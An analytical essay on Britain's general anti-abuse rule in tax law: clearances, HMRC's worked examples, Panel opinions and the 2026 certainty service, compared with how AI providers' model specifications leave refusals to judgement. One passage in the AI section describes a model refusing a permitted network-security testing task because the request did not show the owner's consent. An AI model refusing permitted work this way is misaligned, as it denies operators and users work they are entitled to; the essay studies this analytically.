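# Advance rulings, clearances and published examples alongside anti-avoidance rules, and what they suggest for AI providers

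## Why open-ended anti-avoidance rules come with advance assurance

A general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, is a law that lets a tax authority or court cancel a tax advantage because of its purpose or abusive character, even if the taxpayer followed every detailed rule. Britain calls its version the General Anti-Abuse Rule. Legislatures write these laws vaguely on purpose, to catch schemes that nobody has thought of yet. But the vagueness also worries people who are not running schemes, so tax authorities offer certainty devices, which they issue beforehand to help people predict how they will apply the law. These include advance rulings, clearances, safe harbours, risk ratings and lists of examples. Companies that sell access to AI models now face a similar problem, because a model may refuse a task that the written policy seems to permit if the task appears to serve a bad end.

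### A house that passes through a trust

A hypothetical country taxes gains on property at 20 per cent and has three further rules about trusts and homes, each with a sensible purpose. An owner who gives a house to a family trust pays no tax at that point, because a gift brings in no cash to pay it with; the trust takes over the owner's original cost. A trust pays no tax on its gain from a house that was a family member's main home for as long as the trust owned it, because the legislature did not want to tax people for moving house. Whoever receives a house from a trust is treated as having paid its market value on that day, because any tax on the earlier gain falls on the trust.

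Ruth bought a second home for £200,000, and it is now worth £700,000. If she sells it, she owes £100,000 in tax on a gain of £500,000. Instead she gives the house to a trust, her adult son lives in it for ten months, and the trustees give it back. The trust's gain of £500,000 is exempt. For tax purposes, Ruth's cost is now £700,000, so she can sell at that price the next day and owe no tax. She has obeyed every rule, and a relief for people's homes has removed the tax on her second home.

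The scheme is only partly invented. The *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) from HMRC, the British tax authority, describes a very similar real scheme, which Parliament legislated against in 2003.

If the imaginary country had Britain's GAAR, which took effect in July 2013, the authority would ask whether there is an arrangement that produces a tax advantage, whether the GAAR covers the tax, whether it would be reasonable to conclude that the advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement, and whether the arrangement is abusive. In Ruth's case, the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. The third is a purpose test, a legal test that depends on why someone did something, but Britain's version is objective, so nobody has to establish what she actually intended.

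In a real case, most of the argument would be about whether the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax rules concerned. Under the statute, the court considers whether the result fits the policy behind those rules, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement exploits a shortcoming in the drafting. Ruth's arrangement does badly on all three. Another warning sign is a taxable gain far below the economic gain, and Ruth has a taxable gain of zero on an economic gain of £500,000.

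The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers, because a judge who dislikes an arrangement must still let it stand if someone could reasonably regard it as a reasonable thing to do. HMRC's guidance rules out one view that Ruth might put forward, that the legislature should have drafted better and she used what it wrote, as one a person can reasonably hold. British judges once had some sympathy for that view. In the Duke of Westminster's case in 1936, Lord Tomlin held that every man may order his affairs so as to pay less tax, if he can. HMRC regards the GAAR as Parliament's rejection of that approach.

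The authority must then set the tax owed by making a "just and reasonable" adjustment. This usually means taxing the transaction that someone with the same non-tax aim would most likely have carried out. If a scheme is circular, as Ruth's is, the authority can ignore it. Ruth is then taxed as if the house had never left her, and she owes £100,000.

Martin owns the house next door, which cost the same and is worth the same. His son's business is in trouble, so Martin puts the house into a trust to ensure that his son will have a home even if the business fails. The solicitor mentions that the trust will also save tax, which Martin is pleased to hear. Four years later the son moves abroad, the trustees return the house, and Martin sells it. He has taken the same steps as Ruth and reached the same figure of zero.

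Martin is probably safe. HMRC stresses that the GAAR does not apply to ordinary choices, such as whether a hairdresser trades alone or through a company, or whether an airline buys or leases its aircraft, even when tax is a factor. Taking tax advice does not, on its own, show a tax purpose. But HMRC also accepts that the definition of a tax arrangement sets a low threshold, which many transactions will cross. If Martin's does, his protection depends on whether somebody else, years later, judges it abusive.

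In the meantime, Martin has to fill in a tax return. British taxpayers who assess their own tax must apply the GAAR to themselves, and they risk penalties if they claim an advantage that should obviously have failed. HMRC suggests that anyone in doubt can mention the uncertainty in the return's free-text space. That is sensible advice, but by the time Martin can follow it, he has already given the house away.

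### What a vague law costs

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, from standards, whose content a court or official fills in afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires of them.

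To use made-up figures, suppose a precise rule about houses in trusts would cost £2 million in drafting, consultation and parliamentary time. Under a standard, each family pays £6,000 for a careful opinion on whether the GAAR might apply, whereas a solicitor could read the answer from the precise rule for £1,000. The rule saves each family £5,000, so it pays for itself after 400 families. The legislature should therefore write the rule if thousands of families put houses into trusts, but it should not write one for a peculiar scheme that only three people have tried.

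Avoidance schemes tend to be unusual because their promoters design them to fall outside existing rules. When Parliament blocks one scheme, another appears. HMRC gives the example of people who bought interests in trusts set up by foreigners to use inheritance tax exemptions meant for those foreigners. Parliament legislated against this repeatedly from 2005, and HMRC now expects the GAAR to deal with anyone who still finds a way around that legislation.

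Precise rules also get some cases wrong. If the exemption required three years' residence, a family whose son died after two would lose it, while Ruth would get it by waiting. The legislature could add an exception for deaths, then one for illness, then one for jobs abroad. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate choice from whether its content is set before or after people act. More detail might help Martin a good deal, but it would not by itself stop someone like Ruth.

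So a legislature that wants to catch Ruth needs a standard, and much of the burden of that standard falls on Martin. A certainty device reduces his burden by settling part of what the standard means before he acts. The authority decides now, for one transaction or one class of transactions, what it would otherwise decide in five years, and the standard stays open for everything else. But any line the authority draws to reassure Martin also shows Ruth how far she can go before the standard applies.

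### The devices

An advance ruling is an authority's written answer on how the law applies to one applicant's described facts. Martin would write to the authority before setting up the trust, explain his plan and reasons, and ask whether the exemption would hold. The answer normally binds the authority but not the applicant, so if Martin disliked it he could file on his own view and argue the point later. HM Treasury and HMRC's *Advance tax certainty for major projects* (2025), a consultation paper, lists the forms available in Britain. One of them, the "non-statutory clearance", is a ruling despite its name, and HMRC gives it where there is genuine uncertainty about how the legislation applies.

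A statutory clearance is a narrower assurance, given under a procedure set out in legislation, that the tax authority will not apply a named anti-avoidance provision to a described transaction. Companies request clearances when they reorganise or exchange shares, and HMRC grants them if it is satisfied that the deal has genuine commercial reasons and is not part of a plan to avoid tax. A clearance binds the authority on that provision if the applicant supplied all the relevant information, but it does not necessarily protect other parts of a wider plan.

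In a safe harbour, the authority publishes a set of conditions and undertakes not to challenge arrangements that meet them. Nobody has to apply. A safe harbour might cover, for example, a family trust where the relative lived in the house for at least three years and the owner kept it for a year after getting it back. The commitment applies to anyone who qualifies, although how firmly it binds the authority may depend on whether the conditions are in a statute or only in the authority's own statement. An arrangement outside the harbour isn't necessarily abusive, but its owner faces the same uncertainty Martin did at the start.

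A risk zone is a published rating of how likely the authority is to examine an arrangement. It doesn't cover whether the arrangement is lawful. Australia is the main example. Martin's trust might be rated low risk and Ruth's high. The rating shows where the authority plans to focus its attention, which may be most of what Martin wants to know, but it binds neither side, so he can't rely on it in court.

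Published examples are invented or simplified cases in which the authority explains how it would decide and why, and readers apply them to their own cases by analogy. Their legal weight varies. British courts must take into account HMRC's GAAR guidance, including its worked examples, where an independent advisory panel has approved it. Taxpayers can therefore cite those examples with some effect, though they do not dictate the result. A stronger variant, discussed in the United States, is the "angel list" of transactions to which the authority will not apply an anti-avoidance doctrine. Such a list works much like a safe harbour if the authority stands by it.

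Large companies can sometimes use a looser arrangement called cooperative compliance, in which they disclose their tax risks early and the tax authority answers early in return. Whether those answers are binding depends on their form.

Even informal statements can matter. Under the British statute, an arrangement's consistency with established practice may count against a finding of abuse if HMRC had indicated at the time that it accepted the practice. HMRC would give considerable weight to a clear statement in its own manuals, less to a letter it sent to another taxpayer's accountants, and little or none to a reluctant admission that the law as drafted could not stop a scheme.

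### Six questions to ask of any device

The names are a poor guide to how much protection a taxpayer gets. Six questions are more useful, and the British proposal for major projects touches on all of them.

1. Who issues it? It could be the office that will later check the return, a separate unit, or an outside body. HM Treasury and HMRC proposed a central function within HMRC, drawing on technical and policy specialists.
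2. What must the applicant disclose? The proposed clearance would protect only applicants who disclosed the matter fully and did not misrepresent it. It would also rest on stated "key assumptions", because the project might not have happened yet.
3. Whom does it bind? HMRC, under the proposal. The two departments asked for views on whether it should bind the taxpayer as well.
4. Does it reach the question of purpose? Here the proposal turns cautious. The departments wanted to give as much certainty as they could without undermining anti-avoidance rules, and they expected this to affect what the service could cover on main-purpose tests.
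5. Does the authority publish it? The departments consulted on publishing anonymous summaries. Other taxpayers could not rely on these, but would at least learn what HMRC thinks.
6. What ends it? A change in the law could, and so could the failure of a key assumption. In any case a clearance would be unlikely to last more than five years without renewal.

The fourth question matters most where there is a GAAR. Martin has little doubt about how the exemption works. He wants to know whether someone will later decide that he used it for the wrong reason, and a ruling that settled everything except that would be of limited use to him. (He would not get one of these anyway. The departments had in mind dozens of projects a year, each spending hundreds of millions of pounds.)

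### Businesses that build on AI models

A GAAR is one kind of purpose-based override, meaning any open-ended rule that sets aside the result of detailed rules because of the purpose behind an action. AI models can apply another kind. A provider, the company that trains a model and sells access to it, may publish a model specification describing how its models should behave. An operator, a business that builds a product on the model, reads that document to find out what it may do. In its Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised operators "broad latitude" but ranked their instructions below its own fixed rules, and told the model to respect the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. In one worked example, an operator's instructions permit the model to output any book in full, and a user asks for a book. The correct response is to decline and offer a summary, because a higher-ranking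 section protects authors' rights. A careful operator could have predicted that refusal, but a refusal is harder to predict when it depends on what a request appears to be for. Suppose a firm sells a tool for testing its clients' network security, which the provider's policy allows, and the model declines to write code for breaking into a server because nothing in the request shows that the server's owner agreed. The firm is in Martin's position, but to the model it looks like Ruth. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. In doubtful cases, though, the 2025 Spec told the model to assume good intentions and to refuse only where the ranking of instructions required it.

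The current documents leave plenty to judgement. OpenAI replaced its Spec on 29 October 2026 with a version organised around five values, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for "good judgment" in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address. Operators still direct their own applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version close to the old one in practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. A list of tax examples that contained only cases like Ruth's would have the same fault. Anthropic's specification for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), seems to sit nearer the standards end of Kaplow's scale. It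 relies on the model's values, knowledge and wisdom, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, described a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

OpenAI has compared the Spec to a written constitution, which needs "explicit rulings" to resolve messy cases, and it wants people outside the company to be able to form accurate expectations of how its models will behave. An operator would presumably like such a ruling on its own product before spending money to build it. Providers already approve some customers for sensitive work in advance. But a provider would have to make a model follow the ruling, whereas a tax authority only has to make its own officials follow one. The model's judgement may vary from one request to the next, and OpenAI said in March 2026 that its production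 models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

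## Worked examples in the British guidance on abusive tax arrangements

HMRC does not give clearances under the GAAR, so a cautious taxpayer like Martin, who put a house into a trust for his son, has to use published material to work out whether the rule might apply to him. Most of what he needs is in Part D of HMRC's guidance, a long collection of worked examples.

### The weight of the guidance

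HMRC writes the guidance, and the GAAR Advisory Panel, a small group of outside tax experts, approves Parts A to D. Under section 211(2) of the Finance Act 2013, any court or tribunal considering the GAAR must take the approved parts into account. HMRC explains that it may ignore Part E, which covers procedure and does not need the Panel's approval. *The UK's general anti-abuse rule*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, ranks the approved guidance above ordinary HMRC guidance for this reason.

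HMRC would also find it awkward to argue that an arrangement is abusive after publishing, with the Panel's approval, an example that clears it.

Before Parliament passed the rule, James objected in *GAAR guidance should be approved by parliament* that an interim panel would have enormous influence over which tax planning the GAAR prevented, and that deciding this was Parliament's job. The objection has some force, because if the words "reasonable" and "reasonably" settle little by themselves, much depends on the examples. The Panel is also closer to HMRC than a court would be. HMRC's commissioners appoint its members, and the GAAR Advisory Panel's *GAAR procedures for dealing with referred cases* acknowledges that HMRC is a party to any dispute and also serves as the Panel's secretariat, because the Panel has no budget of its own. This doesn't prove that the members defer to HMRC, which calls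 them completely independent.

### How Part D works

*Bill Dodwell comments on the GAAR guidance* reports that Part D ran to 136 pages when it first appeared in April 2013. It had 33 examples, plus four on schemes that spanned the rule's start date. HMRC took many of them from real schemes, including some that had already reached the courts. Part D sorts arrangements into seven categories, roughly from safe to hopeless.

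| Category | An arrangement HMRC puts there | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| A choice Parliament intended | Giving assets to children to reduce a later inheritance tax bill | Not abusive |
| Established practice | Adding a term to loan notes that changes their tax treatment | Not abusive |
| Precise statutory boundaries | Taking a ten-year lease with an option to renew, because a twenty-year lease costs more in tax | Not abusive, unless contrived |
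| Standard planning with some artificiality | Selling a gas pipeline to a bank's leasing company and leasing it back, while the cash goes in a circle | Could go either way |
| Transactions against the spirit of the law | Using rules for ordinary life insurance to create a tax loss | Abusive |
| Exploiting a gap in an anti-avoidance rule | Buying special shares that produce a £95 million tax loss and no real loss | Abusive |
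| Contrived steps and a tax result at odds with the economic substance | Cutting the value of loan notes to 3 per cent for a month, then redeeming them in full | Abusive |

Every example follows the same order. HMRC gives the background, the steps, the relevant tax provisions and the taxpayer's argument. It then applies the same tests of abuse as in Ruth's case and asks whether it has accepted the practice before. If HMRC finds the arrangement abusive, it usually explains how it would tax it instead.

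In almost all the examples, HMRC assumes that saving tax was a main purpose, so they deal only with whether the arrangement is abusive. HMRC also leaves other anti-avoidance rules aside, so an arrangement it clears under the GAAR may still fail under one of them.

At least thirteen of the examples end with HMRC clearing the taxpayer, sometimes despite steps it considers contrived. In one, a landowner negotiates a sale for January, then hears that the tax rate on gains will fall in April. He delays the contract until after the change and lets the buyer occupy the property rent-free in the meantime. HMRC calls the delay contrived but accepts it, because the law taxes a sale at the rate in force on the date of the contract.

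### Two families with offshore trusts

British residents who receive capital from certain foreign trusts pay capital gains tax on the trust's gains. HMRC assigns gains to recipients by matching each year's payments first with that year's gains and then with the most recent earlier ones. Payments to relatives abroad use up gains too, although those relatives owe no British tax. Trustees can therefore pay the foreign relatives in one year and the British ones in the next, when fewer gains remain. Advisers call this "washing out" the gains.

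In one example, trustees want to close a trust worth £4 million, with £2.5 million of gains, and give £1 million to each of its four beneficiaries, two in Britain and two abroad. If they pay everyone at once, each beneficiary takes a quarter of the gains, and the British pair pay tax on £625,000 each. If they pay the British pair first, those two pay tax on £1 million each. To reduce the tax, the trustees pay the foreign pair first, which uses up £2 million of the gains. They pay the British pair a year later, and those two pay tax on only £250,000 each.

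HMRC has no objection. The trustees had several ways of reaching the same end and did not have to choose the most expensive. The matching order sometimes raises the tax on the two British beneficiaries and sometimes lowers it, and HMRC regards this as a necessary result of having an order. But its assurance applies only if the money is really for the foreign beneficiaries, and not if they are going to pass it to the British beneficiaries later.

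The next example begins with the same tax rules. Mrs X lives abroad. Her son lives in Britain, in a £10 million house that a trust owns through a foreign company, and there are £4 million of gains. If the trustees transfer the house to the son, he pays tax on the £4 million. Instead, within one year, Mrs X puts £4 million in cash into the trust, and the trustees liquidate the company, realise the gains and pay the £4 million back to her. That payment uses up the gains, so the son owes no capital gains tax when he receives the house the following year.

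HMRC would apply the GAAR to this arrangement. Mrs X added the cash knowing that she would soon get it back, so her gift cost her nothing and served only to wash out the gains. HMRC would ignore the cash and tax the son as if the trustees had simply given him the house. HMRC would take a different view if she had given the cash away and the trustees had later decided, independently, to pay it to other beneficiaries. But few people would do that, because she would have given up £4 million to save her son the tax on £4 million.

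### A loan from an owner to his own trust

HMRC's clearest borderline case concerns R, who is domiciled abroad and wants a house in Britain. Under the inheritance tax rules in the example, R's estate pays tax only on his British property, and a debt secured on the house reduces its taxable value. HMRC doesn't give a price, so suppose the house costs £5 million. If R pays cash and dies owning it, tax at 40 per cent comes to £2 million, ignoring allowances. If he borrows 95 per cent of the price from a bank, the taxable value falls to £250,000 and the tax to £100,000.

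HMRC accepts the bank loan, even though R could have paid cash. He borrows on commercial terms and bears the consequences, including the risk of losing the money he invests elsewhere.

In the borderline version, the lender is an offshore company that R owns instead of a bank. R set up a family trust many years ago, and his adult children have benefited from it as well. The trustees want a house that each family member can use for a few weeks a year. They could afford one, but they borrow the whole price from R's company, interest-free. If R is right about the ordinary tax rules, the debt cancels the house's taxable value, even though the money is owed to his own company.

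HMRC concludes that the GAAR may well not apply. Some observers might find the loan unreasonable, but other reasonable observers might not, and under the double reasonableness test that possibility is enough for R. People lend money to trusts for many reasons, and this loan is a single straightforward step. If the trust were new, or if R were its main beneficiary or could direct the trustees, HMRC might well regard the loan as a contrived step. In the next version, R puts cash into a new trust, which lends it back to him through a company, and HMRC would apply the GAAR.

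Even if the GAAR does not apply to the borderline version, R might not save his £2 million, because HMRC disputes whether the debt is deductible under the ordinary rules.

### Real cases from the Panel

The Panel's opinions add real cases to the guidance's invented examples, which have tidy facts. HMRC generally has to refer an arrangement, or an equivalent one, to the Panel before it can cancel a tax advantage under the GAAR. Three members consider the case on written submissions, without a hearing. They can find the arrangement reasonable or unreasonable, or say that they don't have enough information to decide. Courts must take an opinion into account but need not follow it, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022). HMRC publishes the opinions without names, and may withhold one if publication would identify the taxpayer.

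The GAAR Advisory Panel's first published opinion, dated 3 August 2017, concerned an employer who bought gold bullion for two key employees (Mishcon de Reya, *GAAR Advisory Panel supports HMRC in its first published opinion*, 2017). The Panel found the arrangement abnormal and unreasonable. A reader of Part D could have predicted this finding from an example in which a company pays its directors' bonuses in platinum sponge, an industrial material they have no use for, and the directors sell it for cash the same day. HMRC considers that arrangement abusive, but it accepts one in which an employer gives a vintage car to an enthusiast, because the enthusiast keeps the car.

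Nine years later, HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) dealt with another way of paying people without tax. The arrangement used dual payments to provide "disguised remuneration", meaning pay that an employer presents as something else. The case concerned enablers, the people who design, sell or otherwise help with avoidance schemes. The Panel decided that it was not reasonable to enter into the arrangement or to carry it out.

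The Panel usually finds against the taxpayer. By June 2022 there were nineteen published opinions, at least 80 per cent of them about contrived employment schemes. Whiscombe (2022), in *Reasonable to avoid s 455, but is it an unreasonable charge?*, written for Tax Journal, put the total at nearly two dozen and found only one in a taxpayer's favour, dated April 2022. The Panel has since found against the arrangements in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026) and in the July case.

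The Panel's opinions run about twenty to one against taxpayers, but HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has little reason to refer one it expects to lose. The opinions also affect more taxpayers than their number suggests, because promoters sell the same scheme to many customers. By 2021 HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices applying the Panel's opinions to those customers.

The taxpayer's one win is more instructive than the losses, especially compared with an earlier case about the same tax. Britain charges this tax to a company with only a few owners if it lends money to one of them and the owner doesn't repay it in time. In the earlier case, the subject of a December 2020 opinion, a sole director owed his company about £1.8 million. According to Tax Journal's *GAAR close company loan scheme*, he set up a new company in Guernsey, which issued his nominees about £2 million of shares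 that he did not pay for. He then used the new company to "repay" his loan, although its value depended on money he had yet to put in. The Panel found this unreasonable.

In the April 2022 case, the director cleared his balance with new loans from within the group. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer* quotes the Panel's reasons, which were that it saw no contrived or abnormal steps, the new loans could themselves lead to a tax charge, and no value had escaped income tax. The Panel found the arrangement reasonable even though it noted that the arrangement might have exposed a gap in the legislation. In a difference that resembles the one between the two offshore trusts, this director still had a real debt, whereas the director who lost had paid with something that was worth nothing until he funded it.

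### Help for the people in the middle

HMRC admits in Part D that the cases at either end are easy and the ones in between are difficult. The Panel's opinions do little to clarify the difficult ones. Hubbard (2021), in *This week's opinion*, pointed out that the Panel had never seemed likely to find for the taxpayer, and wanted it to consider a plan that the courts might uphold. Hubbard could also see why HMRC might not want to send the Panel such a case, because people who don't know where the limit is will probably stay well clear of it. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the obvious answers in OpenAI's Model Spec.

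If that is HMRC's thinking, the approach deters avoidance with little effort, but it also harms Martin, who may give up a legitimate plan because nobody will tell him which arrangements count as abusive.

Part D is more useful to Martin than the opinions are. His house went into a trust and came back, as Mrs X's cash did. But he didn't arrange its return in advance. The trustees gave it back only because his son moved abroad. HMRC's remarks about independent trustees suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Martin's solicitor could compare the two cases in a letter and advise him with some confidence. Ruth would get much less favourable advice, because her house came back after ten months as planned.

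But reasoning from examples can mislead. In another Part D example, Mr Jones gives his terminally ill wife shares that have risen in value, and she leaves them back to him in her will. The law treats him as acquiring them at their value when she died, so the gain disappears. He made the gift hoping for this. HMRC clears him, and would do so even if he had made the gift on the day she died, as long as she had full mental capacity and the gift was complete. It explains that Parliament chose to let spouses transfer assets without tax and to leave gains untaxed at death, and that leaving things to your husband is normal. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing the policy behind two separate rules. Anyone who concluded from Mrs X's case that an asset must not go out and come back would get Mr Jones's case wrong, and a layman comparing only the bare facts probably would too.

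HMRC also warns that no single factor is conclusive and that every example leaves out some context. Clearing one arrangement, it adds, does not mean approving all similar ones, so Martin cannot treat a cleared example as a safe harbour.

Court decisions might clarify cases that fall between the examples, since judges must look at the examples whenever they consider the GAAR, but judges may not often need to rely on them to decide a case. Hubbard thought that the schemes in the opinions would probably have failed in court anyway, because judges read tax law in light of its purpose. HMRC also expects to argue the GAAR alongside its technical objections, so a tribunal that accepts a technical objection may not need to decide whether an example was right.

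### Help for the designers

Ruth's adviser can also read Part D, and the American idea of an angel list has the same problem. R's case is the most useful one here. HMRC says which facts would help him (an old trust, several real beneficiaries) and which would hurt. It adds that even one of the arrangements it condemns might look different with substantial existing trusts or a fully commercial loan. A promoter could use these facts as a list of features to include in a scheme. The GAAR Advisory Panel has considered a scheme that used ready-made trusts. The trusts dated from 2013, before the taxpayers were involved, and were combined in July 2014 for a "Mr A" to use.

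How much this matters depends on how hard the distinguishing fact is to produce. Mrs X can get to the safe side only by really giving away £4 million, and then there is no abuse. An old trust is easier to obtain. HMRC's main protection against imitation is its warning that a new scheme can be abusive even if it includes elements of established practice. The warning probably deters some copying, but it also weakens the assurance for honest readers.

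Some promoters seem to have ignored the examples. In one from 2013, a widow in poor health puts about £2 million into a new company that does no business, then transfers her shares to a trust for its employees, who are herself and her two advisers. After her death her children can benefit from the trust, largely free of inheritance tax. HMRC calls this abusive. In an opinion of January 2026, the Panel found that people had acted unreasonably when they acquired shares in a company and gave them to an employee trust to avoid the same tax. HMRC published a companion opinion, on shares in an existing company, in July 2026. The GAAR covers only arrangements made since 17 July 2013, so the people in the January case went ahead after HMRC had published its example, though the example may have deterred others.

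### Examples from 2013

Part D has mostly stayed the same, even though tax law changes every year. The Panel approved a revised edition in 2017, but HMRC's *Part D notes on amendments to 30 January 2015 GAAR guidance* (2017) states that there was no substantive review of the examples. HMRC's *Part D notes on amendments to 31 March 2017 GAAR guidance* (2020) lists only two changes, a reference to the Panel's opinions and a note that every current example but one dates from April 2013. The exception, from January 2015, is about extracting cash from an employee trust. HMRC updated only the rest of the guidance in July 2021, and its web page for the latest version, *Tax avoidance*, still has the 2020 edition of Part D.

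HMRC says the examples are now meant to teach the method, and an old example can still do that. But the examples of acceptable planning seem to have gone out of date the most. In 2017 HMRC updated three passages for changes in the law, and all three described acceptable planning. It deleted a reference to a type of share scheme from its list of established practices, because Parliament had removed the tax advantage in 2015, and it noted in two examples that the legislation had changed. The only example it has added since 2013 and kept describes an abusive arrangement.

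One of the annotated examples shows the danger of relying on an example after the law has changed. A grandfather, C, wants to leave money in trust for seven grandchildren. If he creates the trusts on the same day, the tax rules count them together, so he creates one a day for a week, with £100 in each, and leaves each trust £250,000 in his will. HMRC had lost a court case about this practice in 2003, and Parliament had left the law as it was, so HMRC accepted the practice as established. Parliament has since changed the rules, and HMRC's 2017 notes confirm that a grandfather who copied C would no longer get the same tax result. If he added an ingenious step to get round the new rules, his arrangement could fall into the category of those that exploit gaps in anti-avoidance legislation, where all of HMRC's examples are abusive.

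HMRC keeps earlier editions online so that taxpayers can consult the one that was current when they acted. The Panel also uses the edition that was current at the time. For the scheme with the ready-made trusts, it used the April 2013 guidance.

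## Britain's refusal to give clearances under its general rule

HMRC refuses to tell taxpayers in advance whether the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) applies to them. This policy goes back to Graham Aaronson, a senior barrister, who argued in 2011 that a well-designed rule would not need clearances.

### Aaronson's argument

In December 2010 a minister asked Aaronson to study whether Britain should have a GAAR. The study was to consider whether such a rule could deter and counter tax avoidance while providing certainty and keeping the tax system attractive to business (Hansard, 2011).

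Aaronson first concluded that Britain needed a new measure against tax avoidance. Judges already read tax laws according to their purpose, Parliament had passed specific anti-avoidance rules, and a regime introduced in 2004 required disclosure of avoidance schemes. But he thought these measures could not deal with some of the worst schemes, Tax Journal reported.

A broad GAAR might deal with abusive tax schemes, but Aaronson saw a real risk that it would also undermine responsible tax planning. The government would have to offer clearances to reduce that risk. He objected that clearances would place very substantial burdens on taxpayers and HMRC, and would in practice make HMRC "the arbiter of the limits of responsible tax planning". He therefore proposed a narrow rule that would apply only to abnormal arrangements contrived to achieve an abusive tax result. The rule would not affect what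 he called the centre ground of tax planning, so taxpayers whose planning fell within it would not need clearances.

Aaronson's argument depends mostly on the claim about the centre ground. A hairdresser who sets up a company doesn't need a letter confirming that she is outside a rule against abusive schemes, but Martin might well want one. A narrow rule should produce fewer doubtful cases than a broad one, which would also make clearances cheaper to run, but it will still produce some. So the argument shows that a narrow rule needs fewer clearances, not that it needs none. Aaronson could have replied that people with no real doubts would apply anyway, because a free letter from the tax authority is worth having.

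### The advisers' reply

Tax advisers mostly liked the report. The law firm CMS found it hard to argue with, and noted that HMRC would have to prove that a taxpayer's planning was not reasonable. Ashley Greenbank, a partner at Macfarlanes, told Tax Journal that the proposed rule was quite narrowly focused and would not apply to VAT. International Tax Review's *What you need to know about the UK GAAR consultation* reported that the government agreed in its next Budget that a broad rule would not be good for the tax system.

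Advisers were less happy with the government's own draft. Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* (December 2012) objected that Aaronson had confined his rule to highly artificial and abusive schemes, whereas the government's version relied on whether an arrangement was reasonable. Whether an arrangement is reasonable is more a matter of opinion than whether it is artificial. If £4 million goes into a trust and comes straight back out, most people can see that the step did nothing, but two honest accountants could disagree about R's interest-free loan to his family trust. Macfarlanes expected the change to bring considerable uncertainty into normal tax planning and make Britain less attractive to foreign investors. It called HMRC's guidance a valiant attempt to reduce the uncertainty, but thought it failed because HMRC regarded avoidance as unreasonable in itself.

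The double reasonableness test answers part of this, because a disagreement between honest accountants should help the taxpayer, as it did in R's example. The cases since 2013 also support Aaronson more than his critics, because the Panel's published opinions show little sign that HMRC has used the GAAR against ordinary planning.

But Macfarlanes was complaining about uncertainty, which the opinions measure poorly. If Martin had been nervous enough to drop his plan, his son might have lost his home, and it would not have appeared in any opinion.

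### For and against clearances

The main argument for clearances is that they let people plan. Suppose a company will build a factory only if it earns 8 per cent a year. With a certain tax relief the factory would earn 8.5 per cent, and without it 7.5 per cent. The company's advisers are 90 per cent sure of the relief, so the expected return is 8.4 per cent and the company should probably build. But a lender who looks at the worst case sees 7.5 per cent and refuses to lend. If the company was entitled to the relief all along, a clearance would get the factory built and would cost the Treasury only the relief and the time spent on the letter.

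Businesses made much the same point when the government consulted them in 2025 about a clearance service for large projects. *Advance tax certainty for major projects*, the government's response, reports that some of them said certainty would let investors predict their returns more accurately and might persuade them to choose Britain over another country. Their explanation is plausible, even though they stood to benefit from the service and it is hard to know how many investments depend on a clearance from HMRC.

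But clearances would take experienced specialists away from investigating people like Ruth, because HMRC would need them to judge whether complicated arrangements are abusive. If clearances are free, people with very little doubt about their arrangements will apply too.

Clearances may also become compulsory in practice. Once they exist, a bank or a buyer's lawyers can ask why a taxpayer hasn't got one. Martin's solicitor would be taking a risk by not advising him to apply. If HMRC then refused, Martin would probably give up, even if a court would have found in his favour. This is the strongest reason to take Aaronson's worry about an arbiter seriously. HMRC already has some of this power, because it writes the guidance and cautious people stay well within it. But at present a taxpayer who disagrees with HMRC can go ahead without first being refused clearance.

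Promoters could also use clearances to find out what HMRC will accept. Ruth's adviser could send in four versions of her scheme, in which the son lives in the house for ten months, two years, three years and four years. If HMRC refused the first two and cleared the others, the adviser would know which versions to sell. The worked examples in Part D carry a similar danger, but HMRC chose those, whereas promoters would choose the questions they submit for clearance. HMRC could refuse to rule on hypothetical transactions, but a promoter with four willing clients could get round that.

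France, Poland and India all have procedures for ruling on avoidance itself, so these difficulties do not make such a system impossible. Britain's new service instead offers a great deal of certainty to a few very large projects and excludes avoidance.

### The Advance Tax Certainty Service

The service opened on 1 July 2026. It is governed by sections 266 to 274 of the *Finance Act 2026* (2026), including provisions on binding effect, extension and misrepresentation. The service covers corporation tax, VAT, stamp duty land tax, income tax, the PAYE rules for taxing wages, and a scheme for taxing payments to building contractors. Applicants don't have to show that the law is uncertain, and for now they pay no fee.

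When the scheme launched, a project needed at least £1 billion of qualifying spending in Britain over its lifetime. HMRC's manual for the scheme, *Advance Tax Certainty Service*, counts goods, services, equipment and software for use in Britain, but excludes the cost of finance and the purchase of shares. Suppose a company plans a battery factory and expects to spend £650 million on the building and machinery, £250 million on British staff and suppliers, £200 million on interest and £100 million on buying a competitor's shares. Only £900 million of the £1.2 billion total qualifies, so HMRC would have rejected the application.

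It would probably qualify now. By November 2026 the manual referred to a threshold of £300 million, so HMRC seems to have lowered the figure within five months, although the government had planned to consider this only after a year. Perhaps fewer companies applied than HMRC had prepared for, or perhaps it found it could handle more.

HMRC sets out six steps for an application:

1. The company expresses an interest by email or through its Customer Compliance Manager, the HMRC official who looks after its tax affairs.
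2. It attends an early meeting, which is informal but compulsory, and HMRC points out any obvious problems.
3. It applies in writing.
4. A second, formal meeting settles which questions HMRC will answer, what further information it needs and when it will reply.
5. HMRC reviews the request.
6. If HMRC accepts it, the company receives a binding clearance.

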